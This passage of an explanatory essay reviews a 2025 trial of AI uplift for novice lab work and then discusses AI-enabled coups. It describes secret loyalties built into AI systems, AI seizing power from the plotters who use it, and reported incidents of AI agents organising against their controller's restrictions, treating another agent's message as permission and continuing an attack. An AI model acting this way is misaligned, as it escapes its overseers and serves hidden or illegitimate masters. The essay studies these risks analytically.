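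The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For this study, the models' safety classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests) were switched off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. They received goals and safety training but no instructions, and the staff who judged their results didn't know who had used AI.

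| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the easiest of the three, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The main result provides no evidence that AI helped, but it isn't good evidence that AI didn't help either. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead of the internet group. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

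The other results suggest that AI helped a little. On the cell-growing task, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner, and across the tasks it was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the low completion rates, and estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.35.

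Torres's button arithmetic shows why even a small benefit to each beginner could matter if there are very many beginners. Suppose 100,000 people have the skill to cause a catastrophe and one person in a million would use it. The chance that at least one does so is about 9.5 percent. If AI multiplies the number of skilled people by 1.32, the chance rises to 12.4 percent, and at the top of the range it is 20.9 percent. The starting numbers are invented, and completing the tasks in this trial falls far short of making a weapon.

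The trial was easier in some ways than the case that worried Torres, and harder in others. The researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which an isolated person would have to find for himself. They also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. But participants couldn't study at home, and most had little practice in getting useful answers from AI. Models often gave them incorrect details that a beginner couldn't recognise as wrong. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

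The study's largest limit is its date, since it tested models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They point to newer systems made for biology, such as Biomni Lab, that make fewer errors in the kind of analysis participants found hardest. OpenAI's agents of July 2026 could also work on a difficult problem for days and share what they learned. That advance was in computer work and doesn't show that a later model could teach someone to handle cells, but it is a good reason not to reassure anyone in 2026 with a result about models from a year earlier.

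So the trial does not support the idea that chatbots had already turned loners into mass killers by 2025. The prediction that they will do so eventually remains open, and the most direct way to test it would be to repeat the trial with stronger models, more participants and more training.

### Rulers without accomplices

Researchers can't run a trial of a coup, and no disclosed case comes close to testing the fear that a ruler will use obedient AI to keep power for good, so the support for this claim is mainly argument. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) contains the most detailed version. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, who works at the research institute Forethought, and his interviewer start with how people stage coups without AI. This is a sensible starting point because today's plotters need soldiers and civil servants, any of whom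 might refuse.

Davidson and colleagues ask what happens when AI can replace these people. They have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. The likeliest plotters, they think, are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and established democracies would not be safe. They describe three ways in which AI would make a coup easier:

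1. A leader replaces officials or soldiers with AI systems that are loyal only to him.
2. Someone builds a secret loyalty into AI systems that other people go on to use, perhaps in the army or the government.
3. A few people have exclusive access to AI that is much more capable than anyone else's.

Bostrom had already seen that an AI could act without fellow conspirators. The distinction between the three routes is a useful addition because each calls for a different defence. A law could require some of an army's AI systems to answer to parliament or the courts, but it wouldn't address a secret loyalty, which inspectors would have to find before anyone relied on the system. Inspection doesn't help with exclusive access, where the obvious defence is to give several independent bodies equally good AI. Russell's remedies for misuse, such as treaties and campaigns against cybercrime, hardly address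 any of the three routes.

A secret loyalty fits Yampolskiy's cell a, malevolent design, though the people who deploy the system may not know about it. An openly loyal AI workforce might be harmless until the leader gives the order.

One critic of the argument said that a plotter who wants to seize power through AI has to trust it with weapons and government. He can't easily use people to check it, since he is trying to do without them. If the AI is misaligned, he has made it much easier for it to take power from him. The critic added that if the machines did hand the country back to him, that would be a sign that alignment was working.

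The Hugging Face incident gives this objection some weight. OpenAI's agents organised themselves against their controller's restrictions, and one treated a message from another agent as permission. A general whose AI soldiers behaved like that might lose control of them to whichever machine or rival imitated him best. But the objection gives a cautious plotter a reason to wait, and it weakens as companies get better at making AI obey. OpenAI responded to the incident by training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which protects the public from runaway agents. The same training would make an army of machines more dependable for whoever has the authority to command it.

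Machines might refuse orders that soldiers would have refused, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. The GTG-1002 spies had to deceive Claude, which is at least an obstacle. At OpenAI, some agents declined to join the attack, but about 700 others carried on. Unlike the spies, the leader of an AI company wouldn't need to lie to a system that refused his orders, because he could have his engineers retrain it if they were willing.
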